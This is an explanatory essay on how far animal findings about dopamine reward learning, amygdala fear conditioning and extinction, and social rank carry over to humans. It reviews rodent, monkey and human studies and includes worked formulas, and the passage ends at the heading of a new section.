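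A more recent experiment by Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, supports the social effect. They recorded from neurons while people played repeated rounds of the ultimatum game. Probable dopamine neurons responded to whether an offer was better or worse than the norm the player had come to expect, and more strongly with human opponents than with a computer. The researchers found no such effect in a neighboring region. A norm can apparently serve as the baseline in place of an expected amount of juice, but the neurons' response also depends on whether the player thinks the opponent is human.

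Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so findings from these patients may not apply to healthy people. Montague acknowledged this problem in a PsychiatryOnline article about the betting study, but he expected similar results in others because the disease leaves decision-making largely intact. Batten and colleagues add that a general shortage of dopamine can't explain a difference between two conditions in the same patient. They also note that earlier measurements looked similar in people with essential tremor, a disorder that affects the dopamine system little or not at all. But in 2025, Hartle, Kishida and colleagues found that serotonin did differ between the two groups of patients (*Caudate serotonin signaling during social exchange distinguishes essential tremor and Parkinson’s disease*), so the serotonin results, at least, depend on which patients are studied.

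Stimulating the region tests more directly what the signals do. If people learn the values of their choices through dopamine signals in the midbrain, disrupting those signals should disturb their learning. *Stimulation of the human ventral tegmental area increases strategic betting* (2025) reports that electrical stimulation of an area rich in dopamine neurons had no effect on what patients learned, but made them less inclined to repeat their previous bet and made their bets follow the actual value of their choices more closely. This is some evidence against applying the animal theory unchanged to people. However, an electrode affects many kinds of cell at once, whereas researchers working with rodents can use light to switch particular dopamine neurons on and off.

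### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting a reward, which means being drawn toward it, from liking it, which means enjoying it. They argue that dopamine is mainly responsible for wanting.

The animal evidence on liking comes largely from facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, but they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food but don't show more expressions of liking. Opioid drugs delivered to a few small areas of the brain do increase these expressions.

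People can also want a reward more without enjoying it more. Some Parkinson's patients who take drugs that imitate dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, often without getting more pleasure from it. People with addictions may crave a drug more as they enjoy it less. But wanting and enjoying may be less separate in humans, since drugs that raise or lower dopamine activity have also changed how much people say they enjoy music.

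Researchers treat lip-licking in animals as a sign of pleasure largely because of what they know about people. An AI that learned about dopamine from animals might therefore be better at predicting what a person will pursue than at predicting whether the person will be glad to have it.

### Is the animal theory right?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine signals prediction errors even in mice. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that when something good happens, an animal learns by searching its memory for what came before. In their account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

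The two kinds of learning track different quantities. Suppose a mouse hears 10 tones, each followed by a drop of sugar water, and also gets 30 drops without a tone. Looking forward, the tone predicts sugar perfectly, because sugar followed it all 10 times. But only 10 of the 40 drops, or 25%, came after a tone, so looking backward, the tone is a poor explanation for the sugar. In most experiments the two quantities rise and fall together, which may be why researchers took so long to separate them.

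Jeong and colleagues ran 11 tests on mice in which the theories made different predictions. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should be largest for the first drop, which is unexpected, and then shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse. Learning that sugar is good can't explain the growth, because the mice drank eagerly from the first drop.

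Other tests had similar results. After sugar stopped following a tone, mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but their dopamine response to the tone remained well above zero. In another test, one signal led to a second, which led to sugar. The tone gained value from the light in this same arrangement, and this transfer should depend on dopamine at the second signal. The researchers suppressed dopamine from the start of the second signal until the sugar arrived. Every mouse still learned the task and developed a dopamine response to the first signal.

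Temporal-difference learning requires some assumption about how an animal divides time into separate moments, and the researchers concede that an unusual assumption might make the theory fit their data.

Qian and colleagues replied along these lines in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They gave mice extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original signal, and the dopamine response to it fell. When a different signal came before the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The original signal came before a smaller share of the rewards in both cases, so the backward-looking theory seemed to predict a decline both times.

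The prediction-error formula can explain the difference. The error at a signal is the signal's value minus the value the mouse expected just before it. If the signal has a value of 1 and rewards that come without a signal have raised the background expectation to 0.4, the error is 0.6. If a second signal comes before each of the extra rewards, the mouse has no reason to expect anything until it hears a signal, and the error stays near 1.

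The argument has continued this year. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* objects that the mice may have treated the two signals as alike. If so, every announced reward would still follow "a signal", which would protect the original association. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* presents another challenge, reporting that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time between rewards. If the rewards are ten times as far apart, mice learn ten times as much from each one, so they learn about the same amount in an hour either way. Standard prediction-error models imply that more pairings in the same hour produce more learning.

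Some accounts don't fit neatly on either side. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) propose in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* that behavior and dopamine depend on how much a signal reveals about when the reward will come. In the rat experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, artificial bursts of dopamine activity helped rats learn which events go together but didn't make the signals valuable to them.

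In simulations, Jeong and colleagues' model reproduces many of the classic results, including how dopamine responds to the size and probability of a reward. If a patient's neurons behave like a monkey's in a card game, the similarity may therefore be evidence for either theory. None of the human experiments above compared the two. An AI trained on raw recordings wouldn't have to choose a theory, but it would still have to predict what happens in situations it hadn't seen and where the theories disagree, such as when rewards are much further apart.

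### From lever presses to likes

People can influence behavior without knowing what dopamine does. The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied how reward schedules affect rats and pigeons. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on how many times the animal presses a lever. When that number is unpredictable, the animal presses fast and steadily, and continues long after the rewards stop. Slot machines pay out in roughly this way, and people also play them fast and find them hard to leave.

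Some patterns found in animals don't hold for people. When rewards become available at fixed intervals, animals typically pause after each one and speed up as the next comes due. Adult humans often press steadily instead, or wait and press once, and what the experimenter has told them about the schedule can affect their behavior more than the schedule itself.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether a theory of lever pressing describes how people post pictures online. They treated a post as a press and the likes it received as the food. The theory concerns how long to wait before the next press. In their model, the net reward from a post is

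net reward = *R* − *C*/*τ* − *mτ*

where *R* is the likes received, *τ* is the time since the last post, *C* is how costly the person finds the effort of posting, and *m* is the average rate of reward. (They write *m* as an *R* with a bar over it.) Posting again quickly takes more effort, so *C*/*τ* is large when the wait is short. Waiting means missing likes, so *mτ* is large when the wait is long. The model learns by trial and error. If it waited longer than last time and the net reward was negative, it shortens the next wait.

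If *R* doesn't depend on the wait, the best *τ* is the one that makes the two costs together as small as possible:

*τ* = √(*C*/*m*)

With *C* = 4 and *m* = 1, the best wait is 2. If the reward rate rises to 4, the best wait falls to 1. So people who have been getting more likes should post sooner, just as rats press faster when food is more plentiful.

People posted sooner when their estimated reward rate was high, in data covering more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. At those times, the gap between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8% to 18% shorter on the forums. For about 70% of Instagram users, a reward-learning model described the timing of posts better than a model without learning.

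Likes and posting could rise together for some other reason, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They invited 176 people to post memes for 25 minutes and controlled how many likes each meme appeared to receive. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they got 0 to 9 likes than when they got 10 to 19. The effect is modest, but it shows that likes can cause people to post sooner.

Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, have since improved on Lindström's model by adding another idea from research on rats: habit, a tendency to keep posting at the usual pace whatever the response. In data from 2,696 Twitter users, habit and reward learning combined fitted better than either alone, and better than Lindström's model. People who posted more often showed more signs of habit. Younger users and women relied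 somewhat more on reward learning, and older users and men more on habit. da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, applied a reward-learning model to 16,613 Instagram users and found adolescents more sensitive to likes than adults.

The form of the equations carried over from animals, but not the numbers in them. Lindström and colleagues used each user's own history to estimate how quickly that user learned and how much effort posting took. These estimates differed widely between users, and one of the four groups they identified hardly responded to likes at all. No experiment on rats could have shown which users belonged to that group, or that adolescents would care more about likes. Someone also had to decide which events to count as lever presses and which as rewards.

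The model predicts only when people will post, not what they will post. It also leaves out other reasons for posting, such as self-expression or keeping up a friendship. Above all, it assumes that likes are rewarding and can't explain why. Rats don't have to learn to enjoy sugar, but people value likes because of what they have learned about approval, status and each other. The model leaves out this learning, so it gives a like from an old rival the same value as one from a stranger.

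## Do findings about fear hold for people?

The standard fear experiment has the same design as the one with the monkey and the juice, except that the signal predicts something bad. A rat in a small box hears a tone and a moment later gets a brief shock through the floor. After a few pairings, the rat freezes as soon as it hears the tone. Freezing is easy to film and score, and rats learn quickly, so neuroscientists could damage or silence one part of the brain after another to see which parts the learning depended on.

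The most important part turned out to be the amygdala, an almond-shaped group of cell clusters deep in each side of the brain. LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, describe two routes through it. Both begin when a threat activates the lateral nucleus. One leads to the central nucleus, which starts the freezing and supports the accompanying bodily changes. The other leads through the basal nucleus to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and controls actions such as avoiding the threat. Researchers often treat the lateral and basal nuclei together as the basolateral amygdala.

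In rodents, the amygdala's response to the tone peaks within the first three or four pairings, and five or six pairings later it is too small to measure, according to Wen, Raio and colleagues (2022), in *Temporally and anatomically specific contributions of the human amygdala*. In some experiments, animals with a damaged amygdala learned nothing, but in others they learned slowly, with extra training, and then lost the fear unusually fast. Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026), in *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, conclude from this that the amygdala makes fear quicker to learn and slower to lose.

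### Extinction

If the tone keeps coming without the shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, which researchers call extinction. In rodents, extinction forms a new memory that suppresses the old one and depends heavily on context, as *Representational dynamics during extinction of fear memories in the human brain* (2026) explains. The fear often returns when the rat hears the tone somewhere else.

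The Rescorla-Wagner model, a precursor of temporal-difference learning, can produce this effect with a simple rule. An animal adds up the predictions of everything present and, after each trial, adjusts each prediction by a share of the error, which is the difference between what happened and the total prediction. Suppose the tone fully predicts a shock, with a value of 1, and extinction takes place in a new room, which has a value of 0. The values of the tone and the room each change by a quarter of the error.

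| Trial without shock | Value of the tone | Value of the room | Shock expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.63 | −0.38 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| after many | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

By the end of extinction, the rat expects no shock and has no reason to freeze. But the tone still has half its value, and only the learned safety of the room cancels it. In a third room, the rat's expectation of shock would be 0.5, and it would freeze again. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* gives this kind of explanation for why extinction doesn't fully erase a threat.

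The model also suggests a remedy. If the experimenter repeats the extinction in a second new room, the tone's value falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and in another to about 0.13. (The exact halves come from assuming that the tone and the room share the error equally. The example also ignores the time the rat spends in the room without the tone.)

### The missing response in brain scans

In the human version, volunteers see a picture or a colored light and sometimes get a mild shock to the wrist or shin. Researchers usually measure sweating rather than freezing. Many also scan the brain for changes in blood oxygen, which indicate roughly where neurons are active. For years the scan results were inconsistent, because some scans detected an amygdala response to the signal for shock and many didn't.

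*Neural correlates of human fear conditioning and sources of variability* (Radua et al., 2025) pools brain scans of 2,199 people, in 43 samples from 21 laboratories. In the 1,888 healthy people, the signal for shock consistently raised activity in the salience network, which includes the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and is involved in sensing and regulating the body. Activity fell in the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions that help control extinction in rodents. The amygdala responded slightly more to the signal for shock than to a safe signal, by 0.13 standard deviations on the left and 0.12 on the right, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.054 and p = 0.116).

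This probably doesn't contradict the rodent work. Wen and colleagues had already scanned 601 people, all doing the same task, and found a statistically significant average effect of 0.12. The two analyses therefore agree closely on the size of the effect and differ mainly in how precisely they estimate it. When Wen and colleagues looked only at the first four signals for shock, where the rodent response peaks, the effect was 0.51. Radua and colleagues compared early and late trials in 634 healthy people and also found a stronger response in the early ones, though only in the right amygdala.

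So most researchers had been averaging a brief response with a long period in which little happened. Wen and colleagues drew smaller groups from their data and estimated that a study of early trials needs about 80 people to detect the response three times out of four. When all the trials were averaged, even 500 people weren't enough to detect it reliably. Most earlier studies had fewer than 30 people, so they would often have missed the response even if the human amygdala worked exactly like a rat's.

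Another popular explanation is that scanners get a poor signal from the amygdala because it lies deep in the head, near air-filled cavities. Visser, Bathelt and colleagues tested this in *Robust BOLD Responses to Faces But Not to Conditioned Threat* (2021) by showing 98 people two faces and two houses, with one of each sometimes followed by a shock. The amygdala responded strongly to faces compared with houses, so the scanner got a good signal from it. But it didn't respond more to the pictures that predicted a shock than to the safe ones, and if anything it responded less.

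This is the best scanning evidence against a simple match with rodents. However, an early response might have been hidden by averaging over trials in the main comparison, or by having the volunteers learn two shock signals at once. In the larger analysis by Radua and colleagues, experiments with several shock signals tended to show less amygdala activity.

Electrodes inside the brain avoid some of these problems. *Adaptive shifts in amygdala–hippocampal theta coupling govern aversive learning and extinction* describes recordings from 30 epilepsy patients, 18 of whom had electrodes in the amygdala. The coupling between slow rhythms in the amygdala and hippocampus shifted as the patients learned to expect a threat and then learned that it had ended. Rhythms in the same frequency range are important for both kinds of learning in rodents.

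### Interfering with the human amygdala

A region can be active during learning without being necessary for it. For that, researchers need people whose amygdala isn't working normally.

Patients with amygdala damage sweat less than healthy people in response to a signal for shock, according to *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*. But they can say afterwards which signal came before the shock. Patients with damage to the hippocampus and an intact amygdala have trouble saying which signal it was. In people, then, the bodily reaction to a threat and the ability to describe it depend on different parts of the brain, which rat experiments could not have shown directly.

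Such patients are rare, and their brains may have reorganized in the years since the damage. Meijer and colleagues avoided these problems by studying healthy volunteers. They aimed ultrasound through the skull at the amygdala of 25 people, for about a second at a time, while each person learned which pictures of snakes came before a mild shock. Each person also learned a second set of pictures with sham stimulation, and another 25 people received ultrasound to the hippocampus instead.

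People's sweating responses developed more slowly when ultrasound disrupted the amygdala. The difference was clearest at the third to fifth trials, and the responses had caught up by the end. During extinction, when the ultrasound was off, they faded several trials sooner. Ultrasound to the hippocampus had neither effect. The amygdala results closely match those from the animals that learned slowly and lost their fear quickly.

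The experiment has some weaknesses. Meijer and colleagues predicted that the effect would build up and peak late in learning, but it came early. They also expected the stimulation to affect whether fear later returned, but found no such effect. They didn't record brain activity during the stimulation, so they had to infer from the volunteers' behavior and the hippocampus group that the ultrasound did what they intended.

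*The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape* (Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues, 2018) reports a more direct comparison, in which people and rats did versions of the same task. The five patients had Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition that had damaged only the basolateral part of their amygdala. A picture on a screen "attacked" by growing quickly, and pressing a button in time prevented a shock. Some attacks were easy to escape, some could be escaped about half the time, and others were inescapable. The researchers measured how hard people blinked at a sudden noise while waiting for an attack, because people startle more when they expect something bad.

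Healthy people startled less when they had a fair chance of escape than when they had none, but patients with damage to the basolateral amygdala startled equally strongly in both cases. Rats had to run to the other side of a box to escape. When the researchers temporarily silenced the rats' basolateral amygdala, the rats startled more, froze more and escaped less, but only when escape was difficult yet possible. In both species, this part of the amygdala seems to hold back passive reactions when there is still time to act.

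The study had only five patients, and the human task couldn't show whether they escaped less, since the program adjusted its speed to each person. But the result suggests that the phrase "amygdala damage" is too broad, because damage to one part of the amygdala made these patients more reactive to threats, while damage to nearly all of it can make someone fearless.

### The woman who panicked

The best-known example of that fearlessness is a woman called SM, who has Urbach-Wiethe disease and extensive damage to the amygdala. Snakes, spiders, horror films and haunted houses didn't frighten her, nor did being held up at knifepoint. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues asked SM and two other women with similar damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which creates a feeling of suffocation.

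One of the researchers, John Wemmie, had found that the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear in response, so he expected people without a working amygdala to stay calm. Instead, all three patients panicked, gasped and tried to tear off their masks, as the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked. If the patients had the volunteers' rate of one in four, all three would panic only one time in 64, so the researchers suggested that a healthy amygdala may normally hold panic back, though three patients are a small sample for that conclusion.

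Before the test, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up. The patients showed no such fear. They seem to have lost the ability to anticipate a threat from outside the body but kept the ability to panic at one inside it.

Rats also react defensively to carbon dioxide, and *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* notes that their behavior resembles what people report at similar concentrations, such as feeling paralyzed or wanting to flee. So rats and people seem to share the reaction, but it is unclear which circuit produces it. People might use a different circuit from mice, or another region may have taken over the amygdala's role in SM, who had lived with the damage since childhood or adolescence. Researchers could test this by disrupting the amygdala of healthy volunteers with ultrasound just before they breathe the gas. If the volunteers still panicked,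 reorganization after damage couldn't be the explanation.

The disagreement between rodent and human findings on learned threats therefore seems to come mostly from how researchers analyzed the scans. The species may still differ when the threat is suffocation.

### One system or two?

LeDoux did much of the work on the rodent amygdala circuit, but he thinks many scientists have misunderstood what it does. He and Pine argue that it produces defensive responses, such as freezing and a racing heart, largely without consciousness. They think the feeling of fear comes from a second system, mainly in the cortex, which also handles attention and working memory. In their view, the amygdala affects the feeling only indirectly, for example by causing bodily arousal that the person then notices.

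How afraid people say they are is often a poor guide to how their bodies react. A threatening picture shown too briefly for people to notice can activate the amygdala and make them sweat, even though they report no fear. People with blindsight react in much the same way to threats in a part of the visual field that brain damage has left them unable to see consciously. Patients with amygdala damage, including SM, can still feel fear or panic.

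If LeDoux and Pine are right, a standard test for anxiety drugs is flawed. Rodents avoid bright, open spaces, so a compound that makes them spend more time there becomes a candidate for treating people. But patients usually seek help because of how they feel, and the compound may act only on the system that controls defensive behavior. Drugs that block receptors for corticotropin-releasing hormone, which is involved in stress, reduced defensive behavior in animals but did very little for patients. This fits the theory, although drugs that work in animals fail in people for many other reasons too.

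Fanselow and Pennington replied in *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear* that a single integrated system produces both the feelings and the bodily responses of fear. In their view, the two rise together as people learn a threat, fall together during extinction, and return together. People with anxiety disorders have too much of both, and patients with amygdala damage had less of both when they faced threats. They doubt that the amygdala is the only source of fear, but they think it belongs to a larger hub that coordinates the whole reaction. They add that nobody has shown that a person can feel fear without any bodily or behavioral response.

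They also worry that if psychiatrists accepted the theory, researchers would lose most of what they have learned from animals. Researchers would then have to rely on what people say about their feelings, which is hard to measure precisely and impossible to get from anyone without language.

Pine and LeDoux answered that later studies of patients with amygdala damage had found the opposite of what Fanselow and Pennington described. They still considered the correlation between feelings and bodily responses poor. They said they did not want to abandon animal research, because the two systems interact and calming the body can indirectly calm the mind. But they wanted researchers to apply it only to responses that can be measured in both animals and people. They also argued that self-reports are at least as reliable as physiological measures of fear.

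SM's panic is weaker evidence for two systems than it seems. She felt terror, but she also gasped and her heart raced, so the feeling and the bodily response occurred together. Her case shows that both can happen without the amygdala, but Fanselow and Pennington's account allows for this because its hub includes more than the amygdala. Her case does count against the idea that the amygdala is the brain's "fear center", but both sides reject that idea.

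### Telling the theories apart

The most useful evidence would come from changing one response and seeing whether the other changes with it. The ultrasound experiment came close to this. Disrupting the amygdala changed how much people sweated, but not how unpleasant or arousing they later said the pictures were. It also made them overestimate how often the threatening pictures had led to a shock, even though their bodies had been slower to react to those pictures. These results favor two systems only slightly, because the volunteers gave their ratings once, after the whole task, and a difference in how they felt during it might not have shown up in the ratings.

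Stimulating the amygdala with electrodes has produced emotions in some studies but not in others. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, stimulation improved patients' memory for objects a day later, but they couldn't tell when it was on and reported no emotion. In *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions*, stimulation produced various emotions and changes in breathing, heart and gut. Two patients in *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* had vivid mental images with an emotional tone. Stronger stimulation can spread well beyond the amygdala, so these feelings might have come from the cortex.

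Finding a bodily response without a feeling can't settle whether one system produces both. Fanselow and Pennington allow that a single system might have different thresholds for different responses. Suppose people sweat when a threat reaches 2 on some scale and feel afraid when it reaches 5. A threat of 3 would then cause sweating without fear, as in the experiments with hidden pictures, but no threat could cause fear without sweating. If researchers disturbed the prefrontal cortex and people felt less afraid while sweating as much as before, a higher threshold for feeling could still explain the result within a single system. If researchers could also block the defensive responses while people felt as frightened as ever, the threshold for feeling would have to be both higher and lower than the threshold for those responses, which would be strong evidence against a single system.

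The nearest thing to this so far also involves carbon dioxide. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* reports that the gas can make people feel anxious without the stronger startle that depends on the amygdala. But it also aroused their bodies in other ways, so this wasn't fear without any bodily response. The result suggests that defensive responses come from more than one place, and that "two systems" may be too few.

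The dispute affects what an AI could learn about fear from rats. If Fanselow and Pennington are right, a model that predicts freezing well has learned something about how afraid an animal feels, and could probably learn something about people's feelings in the same way. On LeDoux and Pine's view, the model has learned about defensive responses, which people share, but very little about the feeling. Labeling the data "fear" wouldn't help, because, as *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* (2022) explains, the behaviorists who dominated animal psychology for decades often used the word for a hypothetical link between a stimulus and a response, without meaning that the animal felt anything.

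Neither theory would let the AI work out what a particular person is afraid of. People can learn that something is dangerous from a single sentence, without experiencing it. They also worry about things that no tone could signal to a rat, such as whether their lives have meaning. In the laboratory studies analyzed by Radua and colleagues, telling people in advance something about how the signals and shocks were related changed how strongly several brain regions responded.

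### From extinction to exposure therapy

In exposure therapy, patients face what they fear while nothing terrible happens. A man who is afraid of dogs might start with photographs, then watch a dog from across the street, and eventually pet one. This is much like playing the tone without the shock, so therapists have used findings about extinction to try to improve exposure therapy.

In the example with the tone and the rooms, the fear went away in one room and came back in the next. The same could happen to a patient who practices only in a clinic. He may have learned only that dogs are safe when a therapist is watching. Exposure in several places should make the learning more general. LeDoux and Pine say animal research has suggested this change to therapy, along with others such as changing the timing of sessions and occasionally letting the feared outcome happen.

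Researchers also looked for a drug that would make extinction work better. D-cycloserine, an old antibiotic for tuberculosis, strengthens extinction in animals. It acts on receptors for glutamate, a signaling chemical involved in learning. A patient would take it around the time of a therapy session to learn more from the session, not to feel calmer.

The drug's first results in patients were promising, but later ones were inconsistent. LeDoux and Pine reported in 2016 that when researchers combined the first 21 studies, they found no overall benefit. This is a disappointing outcome for one of the most direct attempts to turn extinction research into a treatment. But it doesn't show that extinction works differently in people, because the drug could fail even if the learning is the same.

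LeDoux and Pine mention several possible reasons for the inconsistency, including how anxious patients became during the exposure and whether they avoided what they feared. A rat in a box has to hear every tone, but a patient who is afraid of dogs can look away from the dog or tell himself that the therapist will step in. If he learns little from the session, D-cycloserine has little to strengthen. If he leaves while he is still terrified, the drug might even strengthen the fear. The measure could matter too. If the drug mainly weakens defensive responses, a study that asks patients how afraid they feel might miss a benefit that would show up in their heart rate or in how close they will get to a dog.

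## Do findings about rank and dominance hold for people?

Rank exists only between animals, whereas a rat can learn to fear a tone while alone in a box. A dominant animal is one that others in its group regularly give way to, so researchers have to watch animals compete before they can look for rank in the brain.

Researchers usually measure rank in mice with the tube test. Two mice enter opposite ends of a tube too narrow for them to pass each other, and the one that backs out loses. Early versions used hungry mice and a food reward, but hunger turned out to make little difference, as *Behavioral tests for the assessment of social hierarchy in mice* explains, so later researchers left it out. In a cage of four, each mouse meets the other three, and after a few weeks the results usually settle into a stable order. Xiong, Amado-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Social status impacts T-cell responses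 through synapse strength in the prefrontal cortex*, found that higher-ranking males also made more courtship calls when they met a female, so the test seems to measure more than the ability to win in a tube. The test doesn't suit every mouse, however, and *Strain-Dependent Network Activity Differences Underlie Social Decision-Making in Male Mice* describes using it for one strain and a urine-marking test for another, because earlier work had found each test reliable in that strain.

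With monkeys, researchers record who threatens whom and who moves out of the way. They often turn these contests into Elo ratings, a system from chess. All the monkeys start with the same rating, and after each contest the winner takes points from the loser:

points = *k*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the winner's chance of winning, calculated from the ratings before the contest, and *k* sets how fast ratings change. Suppose *k* is 100 and two monkeys start out equal. The winner of their first contest gains 50 points and the loser drops 50, which puts the winner 100 points ahead. In the chess formula, that lead gives her a 64% chance of winning again. If she does, she gains only 36 points, but if she loses, the other monkey gains 64. Prediction errors therefore change the ratings, much as they change the monkey's expectation of juice.

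### Changing a mouse's rank

In 2011 Hailan Hu's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences examined the medial prefrontal cortex of mice that lived together. (Anatomists disagree about which human area, if any, corresponds to it.) *Bidirectional Control of Social Hierarchy by Synaptic Efficacy in Medial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that neurons there received stronger excitatory signals in higher-ranking mice. High rank could have caused this, so the researchers used viruses to change the strength of the connections carrying these signals. Strengthening the connections raised a mouse's rank, and weakening them lowered it. The strengthened connections were almost twice as strong as normal, according to Medical Xpress' *Social hierarchy prewired in the brain* (2011).

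Rank can also change within a single contest. In *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2017) found prefrontal neurons that fired when a mouse made an effort in the tube. Activating the area made a mouse win at once, and inhibiting it made the mouse lose. Longer-lasting changes in rank depended on connections to this area from the thalamus, deeper in the brain, and a history of winning affected those connections. The same circuit allowed a mouse that had become dominant in one kind of contest to do better in another.

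In *Cortical ensembles orchestrate social competition via hypothalamic outputs* (2022), Padilla-Coreano, Batra and colleagues recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of mice while pairs of cage mates competed for a drink that arrived during a tone. From the neurons' activity alone, a classifier could identify whether a mouse was the dominant or subordinate member of its pair. About 30 seconds before a trial began, it could also predict better than chance whether the mouse would win the drink. The researchers could also decode a mouse's rank in its cage while the mouse was alone. But they couldn't rule out that the neurons represented a familiar opponent, and past encounters with it, rather than rank itself.

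The researchers also stimulated the prefrontal neurons that connect to the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control eating and other basic behavior. The stimulated mice won more drinks and spent less time out of position after a shove. They didn't eat more or try harder for drinks when they were alone, so the effect seems specific to competition.

More recent recordings suggest that the prefrontal cortex has more to do with competing than with rank. *Postsynaptic lncRNA Sera/Pkm2 pathway orchestrates the transition from social competition to rank* reports on 379 prefrontal neurons in 10 middle-ranked mice. About 26% of the neurons responded differently to winning and losing, but only 8% responded differently to higher-ranking and lower-ranking rivals. Other brain areas are also involved. *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata* describes a pathway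 that affects rank in male mice and runs from the midbrain to a major source of serotonin.

### Looking for rank in human brains

Researchers can't ethically inject a virus into volunteers' brains to see whether their rank rises, so most of the human evidence comes from scanning people while they think about someone else's rank.

Ligneul (2017), in *Social brains and divides*, had volunteers compete at judging which way most of the arrows on a screen pointed. They beat one opponent about a third of the time, another half the time and another two thirds of the time. When they later saw the opponents' faces, activity in parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex and the superior temporal sulcus reflected the opponents' ranks. Kumaran, Melo and Duzel (2012), in *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies*, taught volunteers a hierarchy of people and a nonsocial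 one. Activity in the amygdala followed their growing knowledge of the social hierarchy but not of the other one. Amygdala activity also reflected each person's rank, and in volunteers with a more robust rank signal, rank had more influence on investment decisions.

Some findings in people match the animal work. Padilla-Coreano and colleagues mention that neurons in the monkey amygdala fire according to the rank of the monkey whose face is on the screen. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* reports that the sizes of the amygdala, the hypothalamus and parts of the basal ganglia vary with rank in macaques. *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit* notes that when people compete, activity in their medial prefrontal cortex reflects how dominant the opponent is.

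People and animals seem to use some of the same brain regions to keep track of rank, but the evidence that changing those regions changes rank comes only from animals. The mouse experiments were also mostly about a mouse's own rank and how hard it competes, while the human scans were mostly about recognizing the rank of others. Reviewers compared the macaque results with human studies of brain size, but those studies measured how many friends and contacts people had, not their rank. The pathway that made mice win more drinks leads to the hypothalamus, and *Understanding control instinctive behaviour*, an interview from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, points out that the hypothalamus is too small for ordinary brain scans to show clearly.

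### Giving monkeys a rank

People with low status tend to have worse health, but it is hard to tell whether low status is the cause. Illness can make someone lose a job, and poor people also have worse housing and medical care. A direct test would assign people a status at random and measure their health a year later.

Snyder-Mackler and colleagues (2016), in *Social status alters immune regulation and response to infection in macaques*, came close to doing this with 45 female rhesus macaques. They formed nine groups of five by adding one monkey at a time, because females who join a group earlier usually rank higher. After a year they put monkeys of the same or similar rank together in new groups, again one at a time, so most of them had to change rank. Jenny Tung, one of the researchers, compared this in Scientific American's *Who's Top Monkey?* to making a group entirely of CEOs, some of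 whom would end up at the bottom.

The researchers only partly controlled the monkeys' rank. Order of arrival accounted for about 32% of the variation in rank in the first year and 46% in the second (the squares of the correlations they report). But a monkey's rank in one year was almost unrelated to her rank in the other, so a lasting trait such as good health can't easily explain effects that appeared in both years.

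Rank affected the activity of 1,676 genes in natural killer cells, which are immune cells that attack infected cells. It affected 284 genes in helper T cells and had no detectable effect on genes in monocytes. For about 80% of the affected genes in natural killer cells, the effect went in the same direction in both years, so gene activity largely changed when rank did. When the researchers exposed blood samples to a component of bacteria, cells from low-ranking females had a stronger inflammatory response, while the response of cells from high-ranking females was more antiviral.

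Grooming accounted for more of the effect of rank than harassment did. Low-ranking females were harassed more and took part in less grooming, which is how macaques maintain friendly relationships. In natural killer cells, differences in grooming helped explain the effect of rank on 33% of the affected genes, compared with 8% for differences in harassment.

A later experiment measured an outcome more closely related to health. In *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure* (2026), Barroso-Batista, Campbell and colleagues assigned ranks to 47 female monkeys in the same way and gave them a flu vaccine. The top quarter produced about 50% more antibodies than the bottom quarter. A second antibody test found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. The researchers then reshuffled the groups and gave a booster about a year after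 the first shot. A monkey's response to the booster depended on her rank at the first vaccination, with no detectable effect of her current rank. Some effects of low status may therefore persist after a monkey rises in rank.

### Status and health in people

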